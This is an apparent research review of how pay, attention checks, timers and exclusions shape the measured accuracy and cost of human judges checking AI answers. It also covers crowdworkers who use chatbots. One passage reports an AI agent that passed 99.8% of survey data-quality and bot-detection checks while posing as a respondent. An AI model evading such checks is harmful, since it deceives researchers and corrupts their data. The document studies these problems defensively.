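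| Payment | Share of AI guesses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for any right answer of one's own | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Acceptance fell by more than 30 percentage points, while accuracy moved by about one point in either direction. Holstein and colleagues report the changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, which would ordinarily be well within what chance could produce.

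Some participants who appeared to judge independently were copying the AI. Participants could look at the AI's guess, choose to classify the picture themselves and then enter the same answer. Those on the general bonus matched the AI in this way 45% of the time, compared with 17% for those on the ordinary reward. Some must have honestly agreed with it, but others said they were doing it for the money. A researcher who measured over-reliance only by how often people clicked "accept" would have overestimated how much the bonus reduced it.

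The bonus for pictures on which the AI was unsure looked more useful for one subset, the pictures that people generally classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Jain and colleagues also had people judge the sentences that their AI was unsure about, but they paid for overall accuracy, not for disagreeing with the AI or ignoring it.

### Why the results differ

How much a bonus can raise accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. When a judge works out her own answer instead of accepting the AI's, her accuracy on that question changes from the AI's to that of an unassisted judge. On Jain and colleagues' sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted judges 67.3%. If a bonus led judges to work out their own answers on one extra sentence in five, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, which the experiment was too small to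 detect. On the film questions, the AI was almost never right and people alone were right about 28% of the time. The same change in behaviour there would add nearly six points, about as much as Marcoccia and colleagues found.

Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance only on the mazes that the AI got wrong, about a quarter of the total, so a fall of 20 percentage points would add at most five points to overall accuracy. Their result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the small overall change among the fact-checkers. But the difference in measurement cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because Jain and colleagues found no reduction in over-reliance when they looked separately at sentences that the AI had got wrong.

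The mazes also offered a sure way to find the right answer, which the sentences often didn't. Anyone who traces the route for long enough will find out whether it reaches the exit. A fact-checker can search for an hour and find only sources that disagree, or misread the one that matters. By the test Ho and colleagues suggest, the maze task is strongly effort-responsive and fact-checking is perhaps only partly so.

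People in the maze and film experiments probably also had more room to try harder than the fact-checkers did. A reward of 1 cent, or a flat 30 pence for answering film questions, gives people little reason to question a plausible suggestion. The fact-checkers were paid by the hour and told to take their time. A bonus will have less effect on people who already work fairly carefully than on people who would otherwise rush.

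Bonuses also do little to improve the accuracy of judges who already feel sure. In the first of the three film experiments on pay, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, although they were right only 17% of the time. Answering was worthwhile only for someone with at least an even chance of being right. Because they declined only 2% of the questions, they lost an average of more than 6 cents per question. A larger penalty would have increased their losses without giving them any evidence that they were wrong.

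Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and an AI assistant they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment, they paid people for each right answer and gave them immediate feedback. According to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026), this made people 19 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI successfully when it was wrong. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show how much of the improvement came from wanting to be right and how much from learning that the AI made mistakes.

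## What do attention checks catch, and what do they miss?

Researchers who can't rely on a bonus to make judges careful can test whether each judge is paying attention. The table shows how well the main kinds of check detect strong satisficing (not searching for an answer at all) and weak satisficing (searching hastily).

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trick instruction | Strong satisficing on the instructions | Skimming the AI's answers |
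| Comprehension quiz | Strong satisficing during the quiz | Loss of interest later |
| Catch trial | Strong satisficing on ordinary items | Looking only long enough to notice an obvious mistake |
| Gold question of ordinary difficulty | Both forms, but it confuses them with lack of skill | The reason for a wrong verdict |
| Minimum time | Strong satisficing by people who answer at once | Waiting without reading |
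| Required written reason | Strong satisficing, and weak if the reason must cite specific evidence | Haste, if a vague comment is enough |
| Log of clicks and searches | Strong satisficing, and weak if the judge opened few sources | Whether she thought about what she opened |

A wrong verdict on a hard gold question (a hidden test item) may only mean the judge lacked the skill. Catch trials are easy, so failing them is better evidence of low effort, but a judge can also pass them with very little effort.

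### Trick instructions and quizzes

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, designed a trick instruction to detect the satisficing that Krosnick had described. People see what looks like an ordinary question about sports, but the text above it tells them to ignore the question and click on the title. In a paper version, 28.7% of students with no plans to study psychology failed, compared with 17.5% of those considering a degree in it. A third group also had no plans to study psychology but filled in the survey under supervision, and only 14% of them failed.

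In the first full experiment, 46% of 213 participants failed the attention check. All participants also said what they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Those who passed the check offered $3.04 if the soda came from a fancy resort and $2.05 if it came from a run-down grocery store, a difference the researchers expected from earlier research. Those who failed showed no reliable difference, perhaps because they had missed the few words that named the seller. They also finished faster, in 153 seconds instead of 191, but reported being just as motivated, so asking judges how hard they tried is a poor substitute for an attention check.

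A trick instruction mainly shows whether someone reads instructions. Ipsos (2022), a polling company, concluded from its own experiment that failing these checks is less closely related to data quality than many people believe. It also warned that one kind of low effort may not predict another. For example, a judge might read the instructions closely to find out how they will be paid, then skim every argument.

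Comprehension quizzes have a similar weakness. To qualify for the single-turn debate study, workers answered ten four-choice questions about five short passages and needed to score about 90%. Someone guessing had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting nine right. But workers who passed earned an extra dollar and got more work, so they had good reason to concentrate. Passing showed that they could read carefully, but the quiz couldn't test whether they would still do so on their fortieth story.

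### Catch trials in the single-turn debate study

About 10% of the items in that study were catch trials. Parrish and colleagues barred workers whose accuracy on these trials fell below 60% after at least five in the same condition. This removed 12 of the 194 workers (6.2%). Workers who completed at least five catch trials had a median accuracy of 88.9% on them.

The rule is slow to catch people who guess. A guesser needs about 50 items to encounter five catch trials, and then has an even chance of getting at least three right and staying in. If the researchers checked again after each further catch trial, 19% of guessers would still remain after 100 items. At five seconds an item, a guesser finishes 50 items in about four minutes and earns about $17.50.

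Many workers probably never faced the test. The published questions account for about 13,200 verdicts, an average of 68 per worker, or 23 in each condition. That would include two or three catch trials. The true average was somewhat higher, because Parrish and colleagues didn't publish every question, and the busiest workers will have seen many more. But nobody would have noticed a worker who guessed on 20 items and left.

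Even so, the barred workers can't explain the study's poor results. If all 12 had guessed on 50 items each, they would have given fewer than 5% of the verdicts and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point.

Skimming is harder to rule out, because the catch trials didn't require much checking. When judges had only the story, they could answer the catch questions within a minute by skimming or searching for a keyword, for instance because the question quoted the story directly. When judges also had snippets or arguments, the researchers attached material from a different question to the wrong answer. A judge could often pass by glancing at the snippets and noticing that one set was irrelevant. On an ordinary item, both sets were relevant, and the judge had to decide whether each set supported its answer.

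Parrish and colleagues took the high median as a sign that most workers made an honest effort. That seems right, but workers who make an honest effort can still rush. If Mina skimmed, she could get 90% of the catch trials right but only 65% of the ordinary items.

The rule can also remove people who are trying. Someone who searches slowly and gets only 70% of catch trials right has a 16% chance of failing at the first test.

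Using more catch trials at the beginning would expose guessers sooner. Parrish and colleagues did this with their pilot judges, who could miss no more than one catch trial in a qualifying round. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested a similar schedule for visible gold questions, with many early on and about one in 20 after the first 50 items. Workers' accuracy held steady over time. When all the gold questions came at the start, accuracy declined, much as it did with no gold questions.

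### Do checks make people more careful?

A check can improve a study's data by removing careless people or by getting them to take more care. Oppenheimer and colleagues tried the second approach in another experiment, with 144 people. They put the trick instruction first and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. The 35% who failed at first then answered the soda question much like everyone else, offering $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's. They also took about as long to finish. This suggests that many people who fail can do the task properly once they are made to read the instructions.

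An attention check may make people think more carefully than they normally would. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, found that people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, if they saw a trick instruction first. In a second experiment, they found the same effect on a probability problem. The check may have taught people to expect tricks. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks*, found no such effect on answers to ordinary survey questions, so it may be limited to reasoning tasks.

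Judging an AI's answer is a reasoning task, and the answer may well be wrong but plausible. A trick instruction at the start could therefore make judges more suspicious than people who check AI answers in ordinary work. If researchers give the instruction to only one of two groups, they may mistake its effect for that of the method they are testing.

Researchers can also build the check into the work. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid people five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article and write how it could be improved. The comments were supposed to show that people had read the article, but 48.6% were empty, unhelpful or copied from one article to the next.

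In a second experiment, people had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords summarising it, before rating it. Kittur and colleagues wanted a believable fake response to take as much effort as an honest one. The answers were easy to check, and someone who had found them would know the article well enough to rate it.

| | Written comment only | Verifiable questions first |
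|---|---|---|
| Invalid written responses | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with experts' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The fall in invalid responses is too large to be chance, but the other improvements are less clear. Some of the extra two and a half minutes went to counting references rather than thinking about quality. The correlations come from only 14 articles, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

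It is also unclear whether anyone's behaviour changed. In the first experiment, eight of the 58 people produced 73% of the suspicious ratings. The second experiment drew mostly on a new group, and each person did fewer articles. Perhaps people like those eight saw the new task and decided it wasn't worth five cents. Hettiachchi and colleagues similarly found that many workers left after seeing a few visible gold questions.

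An oversight study could ask judges to copy out the sentence that settles the question, or to name the step in the AI's argument that fails. This would make it harder to reach a verdict without looking for evidence. But the questions mustn't reveal too much. Asking Ruth how many particles a unit of salt forms when it dissolves, for example, would point her to the AI's mistake.

### Making judges wait

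Researchers can also stop judges from answering too soon. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, did this in a study of AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Judges saw the question, the AI's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. They could not choose a verdict until a timer ran out. Its length in seconds was

60 × (words in the explanation ÷ 238) + 10

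where 238 words a minute is an average adult reading speed. For a 60-word explanation, the wait is about 25 seconds.

Judges received $2 for ten items. They gained 10 cents for each right verdict and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but their total bonus could not fall below zero. They could say they were unsure without losing money. The AI was right on half the items.

Judges who saw only the explanation still accepted 61% of the wrong answers in one set of questions and 55% in another. When they did give a verdict, they were right about 59% of the time, not far above the 50% they could have scored with no effort. In the first set, showing judges a score from automated checks of how reliable the explanation seemed reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 61% to 45%. Every group had the same timer, so the judges without the score did worse partly because they lacked information,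 but the experiment can't show whether waiting helped.

In a supplementary study, judges first assessed the answer alone, then read the explanation during a waiting period. In one group, the share who said they were unsure fell from 65% to 19%, while accuracy among those who gave a verdict went from 67% to 63%. Having to read a fluent explanation seems to have made judges more willing to give a verdict but no more accurate, though those who decided late may have had harder questions.

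A timer based on reading speed also includes little time for checking. For half a page, or about 250 words, it would run for 73 seconds. Mina skims that much in 60 seconds and works through it carefully in 240, so the timer would delay her by 13 seconds, and she would still save nearly three minutes by not checking.

A log of clicks and searches can show what judges did with their time. In the single-turn debate study, for example, a record of clicks on the snippets would show who had looked at quotations in context. Such logs are one of the few ways to see weak satisficing directly, such as when a judge opens one source and stops. They need careful interpretation because a confused judge may open more pages than one who knows where to look.

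### Judges who ask an AI

All these checks assume that judges do the work themselves. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often this assumption fails on Prolific. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

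The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably ask for help more often than the average worker.

The rate of AI use may also be higher in oversight studies. AI help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and about half the assisted submissions involved questions of knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning. An accuracy bonus could encourage more of it, because the bonus pays for a correct verdict however the judge reaches it.

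In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, recording keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm these suspicions, and each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so screening by rating evidently didn't solve the problem.

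Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin suspected nobody of using AI in the Prolific group they had asked not to, but there were so few suspected cases to begin with that this could be luck. Preventing AI use doesn't make careless workers careful, and blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk produced worse data.

Workers currently have little to lose by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Where workers had used AI despite a clear ban, researchers approved all 60 submissions that had received a payment decision.

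### AI agents and the platforms' responses

A worker who consults a chatbot still has to read the question, but an AI agent can complete the whole study on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose a machine. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer good evidence that the respondent was human or was paying attention.

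Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many are taking part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated the danger and conflated several different risks. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Some of the reassurance comes from people with an interest in the matter. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two Prolific employees co-wrote a study that found little sign of agents.

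In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who answered surveys for money. In an oversight study, these people's wrong verdicts would count as failures of human checking, even though they may not have understood the question.

The platforms' safeguards are incomplete. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) points out that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". Checking an account holder's identity doesn't establish who wrote the answers, though, and Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. About half the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, a category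 that includes accept-or-reject verdicts. Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending the safeguards to such answers and tracking each worker across many studies, since a few people account for most of the problem. In *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), the survey company Verasight acknowledged that its customers' whole industry could unknowingly get biased results from agents.

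### What AI use does to a study of human checking

Low effort makes people look worse at checking than they are. AI use will often make them look better, and the two errors won't reliably cancel out. Suppose people judge 65% of answers correctly and a chatbot judges 90% correctly. If the chatbot supplies 1% of the verdicts, measured accuracy rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. If it supplies 80%, as the figure for Mechanical Turk might suggest, measured accuracy rises to 85% and mostly reflects the chatbot's verdicts. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the AI under test, measured accuracy could fall instead.

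Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when few judges use AI. Suppose that judges are right 60% of the time without help and 70% after reading a debate. The judges without a debate have more reason to ask a chatbot. If a fifth of them do so and are then right 90% of the time, while nobody in the debate group asks, the group without a debate will score 66% overall, and the measured benefit of debate will shrink from ten points to four.

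Attention checks can increase the share of participants who leave the whole task to an AI. If ten of 100 participants do this and their AI passes every check, they start as 10% of the sample. If 30% of the other 90 fail and the researchers exclude them, the ten become 14% of those who remain.

Supervising judges in person would help with both problems. It discourages AI use, and in Oppenheimer and colleagues' first samples, among students with little interest in the subject, those who were supervised failed the check half as often as those who were not. Even so, 14% of the supervised students missed the instruction.

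## How much does the measured cost of checking depend on pay and exclusions?

Two studies of the same task can report very different costs of checking, because the figure depends on what the researchers count, how they pay the judges and whose verdicts they keep. Even the choice of units can change which of two methods appears to cost less.

### Four measures of cost

Suppose an AI answers 100 chemistry questions and gets 20 wrong. Researchers check the answers in two ways. In one, chemistry graduates earning $60 an hour spend two minutes on each answer. In the other, online workers earning $15 an hour spend six minutes on each, using a list of possible mistakes from a second AI.

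The graduates reject 12 of the 20 wrong answers and accept 78 of the 80 right ones. The list makes the online workers suspicious, so they reject 18 of the wrong answers but accept only 47 of the right ones.

| Measure | Graduates, answer only | Online workers, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per verdict | 2 | 6 |
| Money per verdict | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Money per correct verdict | $2.22 | $2.31 |
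| Money per AI error caught | $16.67 | $8.33 |

The graduates take less time and cost less per correct verdict, but the online workers cost less per verdict and half as much per error caught.

If c is the money spent per verdict and a is the judges' accuracy, each correct verdict costs c ÷ a. Each error caught costs c ÷ (e × d), where e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong and d is the share of those wrong answers that judges reject. The cost per error caught depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If it got only five questions wrong and the graduates still caught 60% of its mistakes, each mistake caught would cost $66.67, even though the graduates would be working as before.

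Judges can also do well on either of the last two measures without checking anything. Someone who accepts all 100 answers gets 80 verdicts right in a few minutes, and someone who rejects them all catches every error. Neither figure means much unless the study also reports how often judges reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

When all judges earn the same hourly wage, methods rank in the same order by time per verdict as by money per verdict. Under a piece rate, researchers set the pay per verdict in advance, so that pay can't show which method takes less work.

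### What changes the time per verdict

The Mechanical Turk workers who looked for planets in graphs worked faster when paid by the graph than when paid by the minute. Mao and colleagues also cite Lazear's study of a company that fitted car windshields, where productivity rose 44% after the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates. If the fitters' hours stayed the same, each windshield took about 31% less time. The company had a policy to discourage careless work, but in an oversight study without one, judges might save as much time by checking less.

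Hourly pay has the opposite problem. People paid for their time have a reason to exaggerate it, as Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*. Workers may also overstate it without meaning to. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites a finding that workers tend to overestimate their working time by 38%.

Automatic logs also have errors, which *TurkScanner* (2019) describes in a comparison of ways to record working time. Timing a task from when a worker accepts it until she finishes includes any time she spends checking email or getting coffee. Counting only the time she spends on the task's own page excludes those breaks, but it also misses any work she does in other browser tabs. A timer that workers start and stop themselves is the most accurate method if they remember to use it. In an oversight study,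 most of the checking may be web searches, so a log that ignores other tabs would make a method that relies on searching look faster than it is.

One long break can distort the average time per verdict. If Mina gives 20 verdicts at three minutes each and takes a 50-minute lunch during one of them, her mean is 5.5 minutes and her median is still three. Jain and colleagues dropped task times of more than an hour when they compared how long judges took, but that cutoff would keep Mina's 53-minute verdict. Mao and colleagues ended a session after three minutes without activity, because someone paid by the minute could otherwise earn money for doing nothing. That limit works for drawing boxes on a graph, but it could cut off a judge who is thinking about a proof without touching the mouse.

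Researchers also set some of the measured time themselves. Mao and colleagues made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph, and He and colleagues used the reading-speed timer, which made judges wait whether or not they were reading. Time limits can lower the measured time. Lim and colleagues showed 30 people photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, then let them take as long as they liked to name the breed. Extra viewing time helped less as the limit rose. They recommend such limits because a flat payment is fairer when everyone spends about the same time on the task. But if an oversight study stops Mina after two minutes, it will record at most two minutes of checking, even for questions that would take her ten to check properly.

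### What counts as money spent

Researchers who pay a flat rate usually estimate the task time in a pilot, and the estimate can be far off. Lim and colleagues cite one study that paid 168% more than workers' actual average time would have required, and another that paid 16% less than the minimum wage it was aiming for. Each verdict in the first study therefore cost nearly 2.7 times what the researchers had intended to pay for that amount of work.

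Platform fees can add a lot to the cost of labeling. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), researchers paid 40 workers on Mechanical Turk to label the parts of each research abstract. The workers together earned about $12.10 per abstract, but Amazon's 40% fee brought the cost to $16.94.

Workers bear some of the cost of checking. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. That figure depends on how they counted unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks, doing work that employers rejected and starting tasks without submitting them. If applicants fail an unpaid screening test, the researchers pay nothing for their time, so it isn't included in the cost per verdict.

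Training adds a lot to the cost of each verdict when each judge gives only a few. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on four questions and 18 minutes on tests afterwards, and earned £18.16. Each verdict cost £4.54 if the whole payment counts, or about £2.03 if only the share for the 29 minutes counts. The tutorial would have added only 22 seconds to each verdict if participants had answered 48 questions instead of four.

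In the second study there, among freelancers who saw only the AI's answer, those offered a bonus for right answers were no more accurate than the earlier group without one. Each correct verdict cost around $38 with the bonus and $25 without it, counting small extra payments for explaining answers or reading the instructions.

### The effect of excluding fast judges

Suppose 30% of judges skim, taking one minute per verdict and getting 60% right. The other 70% are careful, taking seven minutes and getting 75% right. If everyone gives the same number of verdicts, the average verdict takes 5.2 minutes and 70.5% of verdicts are right. If the researchers exclude everyone who averaged under two minutes, they will report an average of seven minutes and 75% accuracy. The exclusion makes the same task appear to take 35% longer and to be easier to get right.

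The effect on money depends on how the study pays, and on whether the excluded judges keep their pay.

| Treatment of the skimmers | Minutes per verdict | Accuracy | Cost per correct verdict at $15 an hour | Cost per correct verdict at $1 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 5.2 | 70.5% | $1.84 | $1.42 |
| Excluded without pay | 7.0 | 75% | $2.33 | $1.33 |
| Excluded but paid | 7.0 | 75% | $2.48 | $1.90 |

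On a piece rate, excluding the skimmers makes a correct verdict look cheaper if they go unpaid and much more expensive if they don't.

The result also changes if judges work for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of items. In an hour, a skimmer gives 60 verdicts and a careful judge fewer than nine. The skimmers are still 30% of the judges but supply 75% of the verdicts, and the average time per verdict falls to 2.5 minutes, with 64% accuracy. A paper could therefore report 2.5, 5.2 or seven minutes per verdict for the same people doing the same task.

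In their first study, Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements. They had registered the two-minute rule in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it to improve their results. But their median of about seven minutes per question describes only people who met the rule, so it would be a poor guide to how long the next 192 people on Prolific would spend.

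A time cut-off can also remove good judges. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer answering questions about videos found slightly more of what was there (a correlation of 0.227), but what they reported was hardly any more likely to be right (0.036). This suggests that many fast workers were doing acceptable work, though the correlations compare different people and so don't show that extra time is useless. The researchers used time as one of several warning signs and looked at unusual workers individually before barring anyone.

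Applying the same minimum time to two methods can be unfair to one of them. If a careful judge needs 90 seconds to check an answer alone and six minutes to read a debate about it, excluding everyone who takes under two minutes would remove careful judges from the group working alone but only skimmers from the debate group, making debate look better than it is.

Whether to exclude judges who skim depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what careful checking can achieve should leave them out. A company that plans to hire judges from the same website needs to know the full cost of usable verdicts, including what it pays people whose work it throws away.

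### How speed and practice changed among the fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues ran several rounds of their fact-checking experiment and reported how many sentences judges rated per paid hour.

| Round | Sentences | Groups with AI help | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 611 on which the AI was less confident | 9 of 10 | 14.2 | 4.2 |
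| Follow-up to the second | The same 611 | The only group | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Third | All 1,918 | 3 of 4 | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Checking a sentence took nearly twice as long in the second round, when the sentences were harder and some judges had AI help. Jain and colleagues found that every kind of help slowed judges down, which makes sense because it gave them more to read. But the hourly figures combine judges who had help with judges who didn't, so we can't tell from them how much of the slowdown came from the help and how much from the harder sentences.

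The first and third rounds used the same sentences, but most judges in the third round had AI help, so comparing their speeds is also unfair. Accuracy is easier to compare because Jain and colleagues reported it separately for judges without help, whose accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. They attribute this to practice, since the judges came from the same pool and many had done similar work in the meantime, including for other teams. Less accurate judges may also have been less likely to come back, which would raise the average even if nobody improved.

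Whatever the reason, the share of wrong verdicts fell by almost a third. At the same speed and wage, this alone would make each correct verdict 9% cheaper. The AI's search results and quotations had helped judges in the second round, but made no clear difference in the third, when the judges had more experience. A study of new judges could therefore lead people to pay for help that experienced judges don't need.

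The time and accuracy figures from the first round come from different sets of ratings. The 475 judges gave about 20,000 ratings, an average of 42 each, and the 2.4 minutes per rating is based on all of them. The 75.1% accuracy is based on about 10,500, because Jain and colleagues used only each person's first 28 ratings to stop fast judges from dominating the results. In this smaller set, slow judges count for more and everyone has had less practice. Dividing the paid hours by only these ratings gives about 4.5 minutes each.

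That higher figure overstates the cost of a rating, because the discarded ratings weren't necessarily bad. But there may be no judge who matches both the 2.4-minute and 75.1% figures. The paid hours also include a tutorial at the start of each judge's first session, so the measured cost per rating is lower when judges stay for a second or third hour.

### Limits, tiers and screening in a 2026 study

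Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether an AI's explanation helps people tell whether its answer to a maths problem is right. Nineteen university students each judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students saw a warning after three minutes on each verdict, and after four minutes the platform submitted whatever they had chosen. They could earn 60 to 100 yuan, depending mostly on accuracy, and the researchers told them to expect about 70 on average. They could lose all their pay for failing the attention check or using outside tools, and some of it for answering very quickly.

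The researchers expected sessions to last 45 to 50 minutes, but they took an average of 27.2. If the average payment was 70 yuan, students earned about 154 yuan an hour rather than the expected 88. The cost per verdict was about 4.4 yuan regardless of session length. Splitting the payment equally between the two kinds of question gives about 5.2 yuan per correct verdict without an explanation and 5.4 with one. These figures are weak evidence of which kind is cheaper to check, because one payment covered the whole session. The platform also recorded the time spent on each item, which would be much more useful for this comparison.

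Students finished before the time limit even though their pay depended on accuracy. They may have done all the checking they could, or decided that more checking wasn't worth the chance of higher pay. The warning about answering too quickly may have led some to wait before submitting, so the recorded times may partly reflect the rules.

The students also differed from typical online workers. To take part, they had to judge at least four of five competition-style problems and one easier problem correctly, and find the step where any mistake occurred. Zhu and colleagues suggest that explanations added little because these students could judge the answers well without them. Weaker judges might have gained more. The cost per verdict also excludes the cost of finding 19 students who can pass such a test.

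The researchers also chose the problems so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. This is sensible for measuring whether people notice mistakes, but it means each mistake takes less checking to find than it would with an AI that is usually right.

### What studies disclose about pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight mentioned no incentives. Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb and seldom explained them. Only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results, and only five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants.

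Participants' pay can differ from what they expect. In one of the reviewed papers, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thorough work, then paid it to everyone. The researchers therefore spent $2 per participant on bonuses, but the incentive during the work was a bonus that participants knew they might not get.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what behaviour they want before setting the pay, test the payment in a pilot, ask participants whether it seemed fair and motivating, and consider how it may have affected the results. Their reporting template covers the purpose of the incentives, the base pay and the reason for it, the hourly rate, the rule for any bonus, and the average and median amounts participants received.

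Kaur and colleagues apply this advice to a study of trip planning in which people did worse on more complex problems. Everyone earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each correct answer, whatever the difficulty. They point out that this may be partly because the harder problems took more effort for the same reward. Paying more for harder problems would make this explanation less likely, though participants might find it unfair.

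The template would make pay much easier to compare, but it doesn't include the time per verdict or the number of people excluded. Researchers could fill it in completely without reporting whether a figure of seven minutes came from all their judges or only from the slower 70%.

### The minimum a study should report

For readers to interpret a cost figure, a study should give at least the following for each method it compares:

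- The mean and median time per verdict, with how the researchers measured it, what they did about breaks, and any minimum or maximum time.
- The payment rule as the judges understood it, the average amount they received, and whether the cost includes platform fees, training and screening.
- The number of judges and verdicts before and after exclusions, the reasons for excluding them, whether those judges were paid, and the time and accuracy both with and without them.
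- The share of AI answers that were wrong, and the judges' accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.
- How much practice the judges had, and whether the questions or the help they received differed between the methods.

A study can report most of this in a few sentences. For example, the study in which some judges skimmed could report that careful judges averaged seven minutes per verdict and were 75% accurate, that these figures exclude the 30% of judges who averaged under two minutes, and that the average across all judges was 5.2 minutes per verdict and 70.5% accuracy.

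## How can low effort be told apart from a real limit on checking?

Full reporting shows how often judges were wrong, but not whether they could have done better. Ruth and Omar both spent a minute per question and scored 65%, but Ruth had reached the limit of her ability, while Omar had stopped early. The table lists six tests that could help tell these two causes apart.

| Test | What to expect from judges who put in little effort | What to expect from judges at their limit |
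|---|---|---|
| Pay more for right verdicts | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
| Assign more time at random | Accuracy rises, if they use the time | Accuracy stays the same |
| Supply missing information or skill | Little change, if they don't bother to use it | Accuracy rises, if that was what they lacked |
| Inspect logs | They opened little | They opened the right material and still chose wrongly |
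| Compare with experts on the same terms | Experts may do badly too | Experts do much better |
| Combine several judges | Accuracy rises, if they slip on different questions | Accuracy stays the same, if they share the limit |

Each test can give the wrong answer.

### Changing the pay, the time or the information

If higher stakes raise accuracy, judges were probably holding back. If accuracy doesn't rise, as with the fact-checkers offered double pay and the students offered a month's income, the judges may have reached a limit, but they may also have felt sure already or doubted that they would get the money. Kaur and colleagues also found studies that paid bonuses for completing a task or by luck, which doesn't raise the stakes for accuracy. Small gains are hard to interpret too. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, average accuracy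 was higher with a bonus of 10 cents per right answer in 19 of 27 comparisons. But the two payment schemes were tested in separate pilots, and many of the comparisons involved the same people.

Varying the time works best if each judge gets one minute for some questions and five for others, assigned at random. This avoids comparing fast people with slow people, or easy questions with hard ones. Consider two hypothetical judges, Ruth, who scores 65% either way, and Omar, who goes from 65% to 85% with more time. The test fails if Omar spends the extra four minutes on his phone, because his score will then stay flat like Ruth's. A rise can also mislead, since it may only mean that the study's own time limit was too short. Researchers should therefore let judges choose their own time on a third set of questions. If Omar still stops after a minute, the missing 20 points are due to his choice.

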